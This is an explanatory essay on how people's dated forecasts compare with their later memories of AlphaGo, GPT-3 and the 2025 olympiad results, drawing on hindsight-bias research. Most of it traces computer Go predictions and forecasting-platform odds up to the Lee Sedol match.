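# What was said before AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the AI olympiad gold, and what was said afterwards

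## What counts as a record of surprise, and why not trust memory?

People arguing about whether anyone can foresee progress in artificial intelligence often cite three results: the Go program AlphaGo's victories over professional players in 2015 and 2016, the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and the gold-medal scores of AI systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Some people remember each of these as a shock, and others as something any informed person saw coming. The disagreement mixes two questions. The first is whether anyone predicted the result, and how confidently. The second is whether a careful person could have predicted it from what was public at the time, which may be true even if nobody did.

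DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owns, built AlphaGo. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional (professional grades in Go run from 1 to 9 dan), 5–0 in a private match. DeepMind made the match public only on 27 January 2016, with a paper in *Nature*. Between 9 and 15 March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a 9-dan player and one of the strongest of his generation, 4–1 in Seoul. That match had a worldwide audience.

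OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, described GPT-3 in a paper of 28 May 2020. GPT-3 is a program that continues whatever text it receives, and it has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's researchers tested it on several dozen tasks, including translation, arithmetic and reading comprehension, rather than against an opponent. For many of these tasks they put a few worked examples in the prompt and gave the model no further training, which is called few-shot learning. Outside developers began to get access in June, and their demonstrations reached a wider public that summer.

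The International Mathematical Olympiad, or IMO, is a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth 42 points. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems, for 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later for a version of its Gemini model. The contest's coordinators marked DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its own.

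### What happens to a forecast in memory

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to judge it more foreseeable than it was and to misremember their own earlier forecasts. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of a literature of more than 800 papers, splits it into three levels: "I said it would happen", "it had to happen" and "I knew it would happen". The review acknowledges that the evidence for separating the levels is thin, but the distinction is useful here because a person who calls AlphaGo "expected" may mean any of the three. A dated document can refute only "I said it would happen". Assessing "it had to happen" requires an argument about the evidence available at the time, and nobody can now inspect the private state of mind that "I knew it would happen" describes.

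Baruch Fischhoff ran the founding experiments on hindsight for his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and published them in 1975. A health-care journal later reprinted the paper as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an episode they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Its four possible endings were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. A "Before" group saw only the passage. Four "After" groups were also told in one sentence how the episode had ended, but each was given a different ending, so three of the four received a false report. Everyone then divided 100% among the four endings according to how likely the passage made each one.

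The Before group put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while students who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. False reports also raised the ratings. Students who had read of a Gurkha victory put its probability at 38.4%, against 21.3% in the Before group. Each group had only about 20 students, but Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment on four episodes, and the report raised the rating in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. A report roughly doubled the odds students gave an ending, and the multiple was larger for endings that had looked less likely beforehand.

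The students also rated how much each fact in the passage mattered. The fact that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 5.78 on a seven-point scale among students who had read that the British won, and 4.11 among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. Anyone who reads the AI papers of 2014 or 2019 today is in a similar position to these students, because they already know what came next.

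In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have done without knowing the ending. They still rated the reported ending 9.2 points higher, on average, than the Before groups had. In a third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the ending, and those who knew it guessed 8.7 points too high. These results suggest that people judge what others would say largely by what they would say themselves. A researcher's memory that "everyone in the field" expected a result is therefore no more reliable than a memory of what the researcher alone expected.

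Some of this is ordinary learning. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, illustrate it with an urn that holds red and blue balls in unknown proportion. Four draws give two of each colour, and the fifth ball is blue. The sensible estimate of the chance of drawing blue was 50% before the fifth draw and is somewhat higher after it. Someone who thought more highly of neural networks after AlphaGo's win learnt from the result in the same way. But if she also remembered giving AlphaGo a better chance than she had, she made the error that Fischhoff and Beyth set out to measure.

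They asked students in Jerusalem and Beer Sheba to estimate the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's trip to China in February 1972 and 15 of his trip to the Soviet Union that May. The outcomes included Nixon meeting Mao at least once and the two superpowers agreeing on a joint space programme. Between two weeks and several months after the trips, they returned without warning and asked the students to recall or reconstruct the probabilities they had first given. They then asked which events each student believed had happened.

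For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students remembered, on balance, giving higher probabilities than they actually had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. By the students' own account, 10% of the events they had originally rated at 0% took place, as did 16% of those rated at 5%. But almost none of the events they remembered rating under 30% had happened, so most of the big surprises were missing from their memories. Other students, who had made no forecast and only reconstructed what they would have said, made much the same error. Making a forecast therefore does little to help people remember what they expected unless they look the forecast up.

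The size of hindsight bias is less settled than its fame suggests. Psychologists usually give it as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within a group. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and called the effect small, with a correlation of 0.17, which converts to a *d* of about 0.35. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found a *d* of 0.39, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.42. If answers follow a bell curve, 0.39 means that about 65% of people who know the outcome rate it above the average rating from those who do not; with no bias, it would be 50%. Almanac questions ("how far is it from Minneapolis to Chicago?") gave larger effects than real events did, so the pooled figure may be too high for something like AlphaGo.

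Direct replications of Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found a *d* of 0.60 with 890 participants. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, a preregistered study of 431 Brazilians, found no significant difference, and a *d* of 0.12 when they pooled all comparisons. An online atlas of replications lists one success and two failures for Fischhoff (1975), *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, but the two failures have the same design and report their results in almost identical sentences, so they may rest on the same data.

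The Nixon design, which tests how people recall their own forecasts, matters most for claims about AI. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, 300 participants estimated the sugar content of foods, learned the true values and then recalled their first estimates. Their recollections drifted towards the truth. The same people got better at judging new foods, and the paper explains the drift as a by-product of useful learning. That explanation may well be right, but it doesn't make the recollections any more accurate.

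Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect on it. Guilbault and colleagues found that manipulations designed to reduce the bias did not do so.

Memory can also exaggerate surprise. Among students who forecast both of Nixon's trips in one sitting, about 60% remembered giving *higher* probabilities than they had to events that then failed to happen. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest, as one possible explanation, that observers had expected more from the trips and so remembered some of the non-events as surprises. Roese and Vohs add that a surprising outcome contributes to hindsight bias only if people find a coherent explanation for it. A result that people still can't explain may therefore continue to seem surprising, however likely it was beforehand.

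### Which records can stand in for memory

A contemporaneous record is a dated statement, forecast or bet, made before the outcome was known, that others can still check. The history of these three results includes five kinds, which the table ranks by how precisely a reader can later recover the probability someone gave to a defined event.

| Record | What it can show | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
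| Tournament entry | A probability from each member of a known group, on a fixed date, with a score to follow | Usually a snapshot of volunteers |
| Platform forecast | A running probability for a question with written resolution criteria (the rules that decide yes or no) | A self-selected and sometimes tiny crowd |
| Staked bet | A limit on one person's probability, and a sign that the person meant it | Covers two people |
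| Survey answer | The expectation of a whole profession or community | Often a year instead of a probability; a wrong answer costs nothing |
| Remark to a journalist | One named person's view on one day | Seldom a number or an exact event; the journalist chose the speaker |

This ranking depends on the question. A good survey is better evidence of what a field as a whole believed than the records ranked above it, since tournaments and platforms attract people who like forecasting. A bet is the best evidence of whether one person was sincere.

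A bet shows only whether each party is acting as if a probability is above or below some value. A person who stakes an amount *s* to win an amount *w* expects a profit only if they think the probability of winning is above *s*/(*s* + *w*). Someone who puts up $100 to win $300 is acting as if the chance is more than 25%, and the other party as if it is less. People also bet for fun or publicity, so even this is uncertain evidence of what they believe.

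The price in a prediction market, where many people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, can be read as a rough probability, but it can stay wrong when correcting it is more trouble than it is worth. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) describes a market where, weeks after Joe Biden's inauguration, the price implied a 6% chance that Donald Trump would be president again by the end of March. The blog's author tried to bet against it, but two days later his money had still not arrived. Such errors matter most for long shots, where a few percentage points are most of the estimate.

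Whatever its kind, a record has to pass four checks before it can count as evidence of surprise or of foresight.

The first test of a forecast is whether it was made before the forecaster could have learnt the result. Fan Hui lost to AlphaGo in October 2015, but a forecast from December 2015 still counts if the forecaster was outside DeepMind and its circle. Retrospective accounts easily confuse the two dates. Five years later, Astral Codex Ten put both AlphaGo matches in 2016.

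A record of surprise also has to identify the exact event. "A computer beats a professional" and "a computer beats one of the best players alive" are different predictions, and AlphaGo fulfilled both within six months. GPT-3 is harder to assess because a paper with hundreds of scores is not a yes-or-no event. Anyone who says GPT-3 surprised people has to specify whether the surprise was that a model of that size existed, that scores kept rising with model size, or that few-shot learning worked as well as it did.

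Go professionals, machine-learning researchers and hobby forecasters had different information and different reasons to speak, so a quotation from one group is poor evidence of what the others thought.

The last question is whether the person gave a probability. "I would be surprised" may mean 30% to one speaker and 2% to another, so a record without a number can still show which way someone leaned, but nobody can calculate how wrong they were.

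### Surprise in bits

Where there is a number, a standard formula from information theory turns it into a quantity of surprise. If *p* is the probability that someone gave beforehand to what then happened, the surprise in bits is

S = log₂(1/*p*)

A probability of 50% gives 1 bit of surprise, 25% gives 2, and each further halving adds one more. When a forecast event does not happen, *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to it not happening.

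The Gurkha war, which the British won, is a neutral example. The Before group gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, which is log₂(1/0.338), or 1.56 bits of surprise. The students who had read of the victory gave it 57.2%, or 0.81 bits, so knowing the outcome removed about half of the surprise.

On this scale, an event that happens after being given a 0% chance is infinitely surprising. Fischhoff and Beyth's students gave 0% to a good many events that then happened, so a zero in an old record is more likely to be a loose statement than a considered forecast. Averaging a crowd's forecasts also understates its members' average surprise. If two forecasters give an event 10% and 50%, and it happens, their average forecast of 30% yields 1.7 bits of surprise, but their individual surprises are 3.3 bits and 1 bit, which average 2.2.

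A high number of bits for one event also does not prove bad judgment, because things with a probability of one in three happen a third of the time. Fischhoff's example was nuclear war in the 1960s. Someone may claim that the chance was 7% or 98.6%, and nobody can prove the claim wrong, because the decade happened only once. Bits measure how far an outcome lay from what someone said. Judging whether the person should have said something else takes either an argument about what the evidence supported at the time or a long run of forecasts to score together.

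The formula's result depends on which *p* goes into it, and forecasting platforms make it easy to pick the wrong one. A platform such as Metaculus combines many people's probabilities for a question into a community forecast, which users can revise until the question closes. If the answer becomes known before the formal resolution, they revise towards it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Metaculus forecast for a Go program beating a professional went from 30% to 90% on the Fan Hui result, and it stopped short of certainty only because people disputed whether that match was official enough to count. Years later, the closing figure makes forecasters seem to have been confident all along, although they became confident only after the news.

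The figure to use is the last one from before news of the result could have reached the forecasters, or one from some weeks earlier if rumours were going round. When a question has a deadline, such as "by the end of 2025", the probability falls a little with each month the event doesn't happen and jumps with each sign of progress. Forecasts from 2021 and June 2025 on the same question are therefore based on different evidence.

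## When did Go experts expect a computer to beat a champion?

Forecasts about computer Go before 2016 rarely included a probability. Most forecasters told a journalist or an internet forum how many years they thought a computer would need to win. The opponent they had in mind varied from a keen amateur to the world champion. They based their estimates on how unusually hard Go was for computers.

### Why Go resisted the methods that won at chess

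Chess programs of the 1990s won by searching. A program tried each legal move, each reply to it and so on for a fixed number of turns, then scored every position it reached by counting the pieces and adding some positional factors. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored about 200 million positions a second. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of its designers, wrote in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that it probably judged a single position no better than a middling amateur. Speed made up for this, because a faster computer could search further ahead and each extra move of search added 200 to 300 rating points.

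This approach fails in Go for two reasons. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, against about 35 in chess, so looking four moves ahead means considering 3.9 billion sequences instead of 1.5 million. Positions are also much harder to score than in chess. Chess pieces have rough values, but a group of Go stones has value only if the opponent can't capture it, and finding that out may take a long separate search. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, extra processing power did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006.

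In 2006 the French programmer Rémi Coulom found a way round the scoring problem. His method, Monte Carlo tree search, plays many partly random games from the current position to the end, where it is easy to see who has won. It records how often each move led to a win and spends more of the next games on the moves that are doing well, so it searches promising lines more deeply. It needs no formula for who is ahead in the middle of a game. It also plays more games when given more processors, so Go programs could again benefit from faster hardware. In 2013 Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, beat the Japanese professional Yoshio Ishida with a four-stone handicap, meaning the program started with four stones on the board. In March 2014 it beat another professional, Norimoto Yoda, on the same terms.

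### Forecasts from 1997 to 2014

The longest forecast followed Deep Blue's victory. "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," Piet Hut told George Johnson of the New York Times in 1997, adding that it might take even longer. Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a Go enthusiast, reasoned that a bright beginner could learn to beat any existing program within a few months. At the end of that year, even with a head start of 11 stones, the leading program, Handtalk, won only two of three games against Taiwanese trainee professionals. Johnson went back to Hut for a 2016 article, reprinted in the Deccan Herald, and Hut replied that he had been "way off, clearly".

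People closer to the programs were more hopeful. Also in 1997, Darren Cook surveyed Go programmers and others on when a program would first reach amateur 1-dan, the level of a strong club player. John Tromp, a researcher ranked one grade below that, wondered whether people would be so optimistic with $1,000 at stake. According to computer-go.info, he said he would "happily bet that I won't be beaten in a 10 game match" before 2011. Cook took the bet and lost. If both men staked the same sum, Cook was acting as if a program had a better than even chance of beating Tromp within 13 years, and Tromp as if the chance was lower than that.

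Tromp, the sceptic, won the bet in London in the last days of December 2010 by beating the program Many Faces of Go 4–0, as the blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* recounts. In a poll on a Go forum, *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), 22 of 36 voters had picked Tromp and seven had picked the computer. After the games, a member reminded the others "just how weak a 2-dan amateur really is". Despite the general optimism of 1997, a leading program still couldn't win a game against a good amateur less than five years before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui.

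In February 2016 David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion, wrote in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* that he had been telling "anyone who would listen" that a program would reach world-champion level at Go in about 2035. He had a better forecasting record than most. In 1968 he bet £500 that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years, and won. He later predicted that a program would beat the world chess champion in 1997. The 2035 date comes from his own later account, but there is little reason to doubt it, because hindsight bias would have pulled it towards 2016.

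Hsu, by contrast, got the date right. He wrote in October 2007 that "a world-champion-level Go machine can be built within 10 years", and that it could use the same brute-force search as Deep Blue. He expected a faster chip, several hundred copies of it working in parallel and a decade of further improvement in chips to each give about a hundredfold speed-up, making the machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. He thought that if it also discarded poor lines early and reused earlier results, it could search Go as deeply as Deep Blue had searched chess.

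AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol about eight and a half years later, within Hsu's deadline. But Hsu had also speculated in 2007 that Monte Carlo techniques "won't play a significant role" in a machine able to beat the best players, and AlphaGo relied on them, so his date was right partly by luck. He claimed only that such a machine could exist, which left open whether anyone would pay for it. He opened the article by recalling that the economist Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, a prediction that took four times as long to come true.

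Most later talk of "a decade" goes back to a forecast by Coulom. Alan Levinovitz watched Crazy Stone beat Yoda and asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said. "But I do not like to make predictions." Levinovitz's article appeared in Wired on 12 May 2014, and the American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on “The Mystery of Go”* (2014) confirms the date. He thought even ten years might be too optimistic, because programs had made little progress in the past year and might need another advance as large as Monte Carlo tree search.

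The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached the same figure in his book *Superintelligence*, also published in 2014, by extrapolating from recent progress. Programs had been improving by about one dan a year, and at that rate, he wrote, they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Adjusting the trend for hardware may or may not have moved the forecast to 2016.

### What insiders could see in 2014 and 2015

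Seven months after Coulom's interview, two groups published neural networks (programs that learn from examples) that could predict expert players' moves. Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey at the University of Edinburgh predicted up to 44% of moves correctly, and their network consistently beat GNU Go, a well-known older program. *Scottish Neural Network Takes Computer Go to Next Level* (American Go E-Journal, 2014) quoted MIT Technology Review's claim of 15 December 2014 that human mastery of Go was "about to fall to the relentless onslaught of machine learning algorithms". The magazine gave no year or probability, but it was right about the direction thirteen months before the AlphaGo announcement.

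Within days, researchers at DeepMind, Google and the University of Toronto reported a stronger result. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) described a network that predicted 55% of expert moves, which they equated with the accuracy of a 6-dan human. The network won 97% of its games against GNU Go by playing the move it rated highest, without any search. In a first experiment, the group also combined it with Monte Carlo tree search. The forum post *Neural networks trained on expert Go games* quoted at the time their conclusion that this line of research would lead to "considerably stronger programs than are currently possible".

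Aja Huang (2014), a DeepMind programmer who co-wrote the paper, announced it on a mailing list for Go programmers. Several of them saw its importance at once. Hiroshi Yamashita wrote "Incredible!", and Stefan Kaitschick thought that "the age of nn" (neural networks) had arrived. Erik van der Werf found the result so impressive that it seemed "a bit suspicious". There was also good reason for caution, because Huang had measured human accuracy by testing himself. His colleague David Silver told the list that Huang had been tired at the time and that better figures would be welcome.

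In the discussion, Detlef Schmicker also identified the missing piece when he suggested that a network might be good at judging who was winning. He pointed out that it was easier to train one to predict moves, because large collections of scored positions were hard to get. DeepMind got round this by having its program play against itself, and AlphaGo's second network, the value network, learned to estimate the winner using 30 million positions taken from those games. Nobody on the list could have known of that work, since Silver said his team had approval to release only what was in the paper.

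A contributor to a chess programmers' forum, in the thread *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, expected the Edinburgh network to help Monte Carlo programs less than the pattern recognition that Coulom already used. Go players objected that a program that finds the expert's move 55% of the time may blunder in the other 45%. A single blunder can lose a game, so accurate prediction does not guarantee any particular level of play.

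The most accurate forecast in the record came from Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, in a talk in Cambridge on 19 February 2015. Charles Matthews, who had taught him Go when he was a student there, reported the talk to a Go forum the next day. According to Matthews (2015), in *Go and AI*, Hassabis announced that Go would be "a solved problem, in Artificial Intelligence terms, by about 2016". The company's program was apparently already at Matthews's own level, 3-dan amateur. Matthews stressed that the wording was Hassabis's, and took it to mean the level that Deep Blue had reached in chess.

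Most of the replies were sceptical. One member offered to bet "a few grand" against it. He granted that the move-prediction paper might be a significant breakthrough, but "probably not by 2016". Another wrote that "whoever makes such statements about 2016 does not know what he is talking about", though he was using "solved" in a stricter sense. A third, Codexus, described AlphaGo's basic design almost a year early, with the network proposing candidate moves and Monte Carlo tree search choosing among them. He wrote that, on that view, only some software engineering remained, but that he wasn't entirely convinced.

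Facebook was building a similar program called DarkForest. By January 2016 it held a steady 5-dan rank on KGS, an online Go server, and it finished third in the server's tournament that month. It was as strong as the best commercial programs but still weaker than professionals. In 2015, neural networks were helping the public programs a good deal, but there was no sign from those programs that a computer was about to beat a professional.

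The first public hint came on 20 November 2015, when the website Re/code reported on a video interview in which Hassabis suggested that his team had cracked Go. The British Go Association passed the article on to its members. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui the month before.

### The news of 27 January 2016

David Fotland, who wrote Many Faces of Go, the program that had lost to Tromp, told Scientific American in *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, "This leap in performance is just completely unexpected and unprecedented." He had taken part in the mailing-list discussion of DeepMind's network in December 2014, so he knew that networks were coming and was presumably surprised by the size of the jump. Google's announcement, *AlphaGo*, reported that AlphaGo beat the other leading programs even after giving them four free moves. At Bostrom's rate of one dan a year, with one dan worth about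 one handicap stone, that is three or four years of progress at once.

Coulom reacted more mildly, telling Cade Metz of Wired, "It happened faster than I thought," in a report Angela Guess excerpted for the website Dataversity. On the Go forum, a member called pookpooi wrote in the *Go and AI* thread that he was glad he hadn't seen Matthews's post in 2015, because he might have answered "I don't believe you".

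Google wrote that experts had predicted "at least another 10 years" before a computer could beat "one of the world's elite group of Go professionals". The press gave a similar account, but the dated forecasts varied more.

| Who, and when | Event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut, 1997 | A computer "beats humans" | 100 years or more | 19 years, if this means the best humans |
| Tromp, 1997 | A program beats him, an amateur, in a match | Not before 2011 | Correct |
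| Levy, before 2016 | World-champion level | About 2035 | About 19 years early |
| Hsu, 2007 | World-champion level | Possible by 2017 | 2016 |
| Coulom, 2014 | A win without a handicap, opponent unspecified | "Maybe ten years" | 19 months (Fan Hui) or two years (Lee Sedol) |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Beating the world champion | About a decade | About two years (Lee Sedol) |
| Hassabis, 2015 | The level of Deep Blue in chess | About 2016 | 2016 |

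"A decade early" is slightly too strong even for Coulom and Bostrom, because a win expected in ten years that comes in two is eight years early. It would be right for people who still thought in January 2016 that a win was ten years off. There may have been many of them, since Metz wrote that leading AI experts outside Google were doubting an imminent breakthrough that month, but Metz names none in the passage.

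Some publications overstated these predictions when they repeated them. Soon after Coulom's interview, Big Think summarised the Wired article with "Experts predict that computer dominance in Go remains at least 10 years out", turning Coulom's "maybe ten" into a minimum given by several experts. Smithsonian Magazine put AlphaGo "a hundred years or so ahead of schedule", treating Hut's remark as the schedule and ignoring the 19 years that had passed since he made it.

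Versions of the forecast also differed on the opponent. Google's version concerned elite professionals, and Fan Hui was not one. His 2-dan rank put him more than two stones behind a 9-dan, by computer-go.info's rule of thumb of a third of a stone per professional grade. The neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote in Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* that Fan was outside the world's top 300. The forecast that Google cited had therefore not yet failed on 27 January. But Koch gave the same "at least a decade" for beating any professional under tournament conditions, which is much easier.

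Even after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October, Fotland and Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, expected Lee Sedol to win in March. "I think the pro will win," Fotland said. "But I think the pro will be shocked at how strong the program is." In the Go forum's poll *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016), 80 of 113 voters picked Lee and 23 picked AlphaGo. Lee expected to win 5–0, or 4–1 on a bad day. He was judging from the five October games, Koch wrote, but the version he faced in March was much stronger.

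## What odds did forecasting platforms give AlphaGo in the winter of 2015–16?

That winter, forecasters on online platforms estimated the odds of two events. The first was that a program would beat a professional Go player during 2016, which most of them thought unlikely until DeepMind announced on 27 January that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. The second was that AlphaGo would beat Lee Sedol in March. The odds they gave the two events differed widely, as did the surprise when each happened.

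### Before and after the January announcement

Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) opened on 22 December 2015 and closed on 1 March 2016, with 131 forecasters. In 2021, Astral Codex Ten described the forecast's rise from 30% to 90%. Another reader of the same chart later put the level before the rise at about 20%.

The blog dated the rise to the Fan Hui match, but the match ended before the question opened. The announcement moved the crowd, though AlphaGo's strength had not changed. Some of the 30% may reflect Hassabis's hint, which had come out a month before the question opened.

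A score that Metaculus publishes for the question makes it possible to check the two readings. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the baseline score compares a forecast with a constant 50%. When the answer turns out to be yes, a forecast of *p* earns

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*)

A forecast of 50% earns 0, 90% earns +85, 30% earns −74 and 20% earns −132. Metaculus averages these scores over the time the question is open. The crowd's average score was −4.4, slightly worse than if it had forecast 50% throughout.

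The question was open for 36 days before the announcement and 34 days after it. If the crowd jumped to 90% on the news and stayed there, a score of −4.4 means its earlier forecast averaged about 27%. If it rose more slowly and averaged 80% after the news, the earlier average was about 30%. The forecast can't have been a steady 20% before the announcement, because the score would then have been −19 even if the crowd had gone to 100% on 27 January. It could still have drifted from 40% at Christmas to 20% in late January, so the reader who saw 20% may have looked in the last days before the news. All this assumes that Metaculus calculates the old crowd forecast today roughly as it did then.

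The Metaculus crowd's 27%, which means 1.9 bits of surprise, covered only 2016. Someone who gave a computer an even chance of beating a professional within ten years, with the same chance each year until it happened, would have given 2016 about 7%. The crowd's forecast was four times that, so it was already well ahead of the "ten years" that people in the Go world were quoting. People much closer to the event also misjudged it. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, a set of interviews that *Nature* published on the day of the announcement, Fan Hui and Toby Manning, who refereed the match, both said they had expected Fan to win.

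### The eve of the match with Lee Sedol

Good Judgment Open is a public website where volunteers forecast news events. Its question *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) opened on 2 February and drew 571 forecasters, three times the site's usual number. According to a review of the charts years later, the crowd there gave AlphaGo a 65% chance on 8 March, the day before the first game, and the Metaculus crowd gave it 64%. Both forecasts had been fairly stable since early February. AlphaGo's match win carried about 0.6 bits of surprise for either crowd, a third of what the January news had carried for Metaculus.

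Some of the best forecasters on Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo far lower odds than the crowd did. One superforecaster (a person with a documented record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments), who posted as Jean-Pierre, started at 10% and went down to 5%. He was forecasting about 50 questions at the time and counted this among the five he was surest of.

Jean-Pierre thought Fan Hui, a 2-dan, would be "very lucky" to win one even game in ten against Lee, yet Fan had won two unofficial games against AlphaGo in October, alongside the official match he lost 5–0. He concluded that AlphaGo had then been well below Lee's level, and he doubted that it could close the gap in five months, because chess computers had taken nine years to get from first beating an International Master to beating Kasparov. He also relied on Myungwan Kim, a 9-dan professional who had reviewed the October games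 on video. Kim thought AlphaGo timed some moves badly and misjudged how the value of stones changes during a game, both typical weaknesses of Go programs. He also expected its strength to level off if it kept playing mostly against itself instead of against 9-dan professionals.

Jean-Pierre put the chance of Lee winning 5–0 at 65–75%, which implies that Lee had about a 93% chance of winning each game. If the games were independent, a program that weak would win the match less than 0.5% of the time. Almost all of the 5% chance he gave AlphaGo of winning the match therefore came from the possibility that it had improved far more than he expected. He admitted that he did not know how well it would play by March and that he "could be making a serious mistake".

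Another user, WJK, replied that DeepMind's own behaviour was evidence for a higher estimate. When DeepMind published its paper in late January, it announced a match for March. WJK argued that if DeepMind had rated AlphaGo's chances at 5%, it could have waited until April or May and would hardly have offered a $1 million prize. WJK accepted that 5% might have been a sensible estimate in October, but thought the match date should have raised it considerably. Jean-Pierre answered, "I don't want to read too much into the DeepMind team's actions."

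The match date was better evidence of what DeepMind expected than the prize money. Members of the Go forum had the same argument in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, where one pointed out that Google had paid $400 million for DeepMind and that the announcement had already earned it more than $1 million of publicity. Google could easily afford to lose the prize, so offering it showed little about DeepMind's expectations. But only DeepMind could play its current version against the October one. Just before the match, in CNRS News' *Human vs Machine*, computer Go experts Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud reported that DeepMind's engineers admitted the October version would have lost to Lee but insisted that the current one was much stronger. Cauwet and Teytaud thought this optimism might prove reliable because only DeepMind could test the new version against the old one.

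WJK also questioned a second superforecaster, who gave AlphaGo 8%. WJK described a bet in which the superforecaster would win $2 if Lee won and pay $3 if AlphaGo won. Anyone who puts AlphaGo's chances below 40% should expect to profit from it. The superforecaster agreed on Good Judgment Open that it would be "a no-brainer bet" and said he would be willing to make it, but that he wouldn't. He added that the site is technically a game and that part of his 8% was "playing the game", so the figure may overstate how unlikely he thought an AlphaGo win was.

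These two people's opinions do not establish what superforecasters as a group thought. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later remembered the group's estimate as about 20%.

### How much could AlphaGo improve in five months?

In *AlphaGo and AI progress*, a post on the community site MetaFilter, sfenders (2016) wrote on the evening the match began, American time, that people generally agreed the version that beat Fan Hui in October could not have beaten Lee, and that nobody knew how much stronger it had become.

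Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a player who is 400 points ahead is expected to win about ten games in eleven. Members of the Go forum took Lee's rating to be about 3,500, and DeepMind's paper put the October AlphaGo, running on many machines, at a little over 3,100. At a gap of 400 points, AlphaGo would win about one game in eleven but only about one five-game match in 150, because luck matters less over a longer match. To beat Lee, DeepMind had to improve the program itself, since more computers would not have helped much. One member noted that about 700 extra processors and 100 extra graphics chips had raised AlphaGo's rating only from 3,140 to 3,168.

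Forum members estimated that improvement in two ways and got opposite answers. One member, pookpooi, started from Matthews's report that the program had been about 3-dan amateur in February 2015 and put it at about 9-dan by October, a gain of six grades in eight months. At that rate, he estimated, AlphaGo would reach about 13-dan by March and beat Lee 5–0. Even if progress slowed, he expected it to win 3–2. He called this a guess "just for fun", and Matthews agreed that extrapolation was little more than that.

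In the last days before the match, another member, Kirby, started from the professionals' opinion that AlphaGo would be a frightening opponent for Lee in about two years. He put the gap between Fan and Lee at 480 points and assumed that AlphaGo would close it at a steady rate over 24 months. At that rate, AlphaGo would have gained about 100 points in five months and would rank roughly 200th in the world. He added that it might already be number one for all he knew, and by the eve of the match he was leaning towards AlphaGo.

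Pookpooi based the estimate on AlphaGo's own history, while Kirby relied on the opinions of professionals who had seen only the October games. Pookpooi's estimate was closer, although it used just two data points, one of them second-hand.

A member in Korea, posting as CutFirstThinkLater, argued that a close match was unlikely whoever won. He wrote that the best human players are similar in strength because they are all near the same biological limit, and that there was no reason for a program to stop at that level. He expected either a 4–1 win for Lee or a 5–0 win for AlphaGo, and thought Lee's win slightly more likely. If he was right, the crowds' 65% combined a high chance that AlphaGo was clearly stronger than Lee with a lower chance that it was clearly weaker, and did not mean that AlphaGo was slightly better.

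Anders Kierulf, a Go programmer and 3-dan amateur, considered the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, he explained that a particular mistake from October would be hard to repair, because showing one more position to a neural network trained on 30 million does not change its judgment. But DeepMind could train the network that judges positions on 100 million of them, add a library of openings and use more computing power. Kierulf also noted that Google had chosen both the opponent and the date. Although he expected a much stronger program in March, he bet that Lee would "lose a game or two but win the match".

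### Players, developers and bettors

According to Emerj's *The 1 Million Prizefight That May Change AI* (2016), Lee had heard that the program was strong and improving but was "confident that I can win at least this time". A forum member reported an interview in which Lee gave himself about an 80% chance in each game. If the games were independent, he would have had about a 33% chance of winning 5–0 and a 94% chance of winning the match, leaving AlphaGo with 6%, almost the same odds as the two superforecasters gave. When AlphaGo was 2–0 up, Hyung Gu Lynn of the University of British Columbia recalled that other leading professionals had also been confident of an overwhelming human victory.

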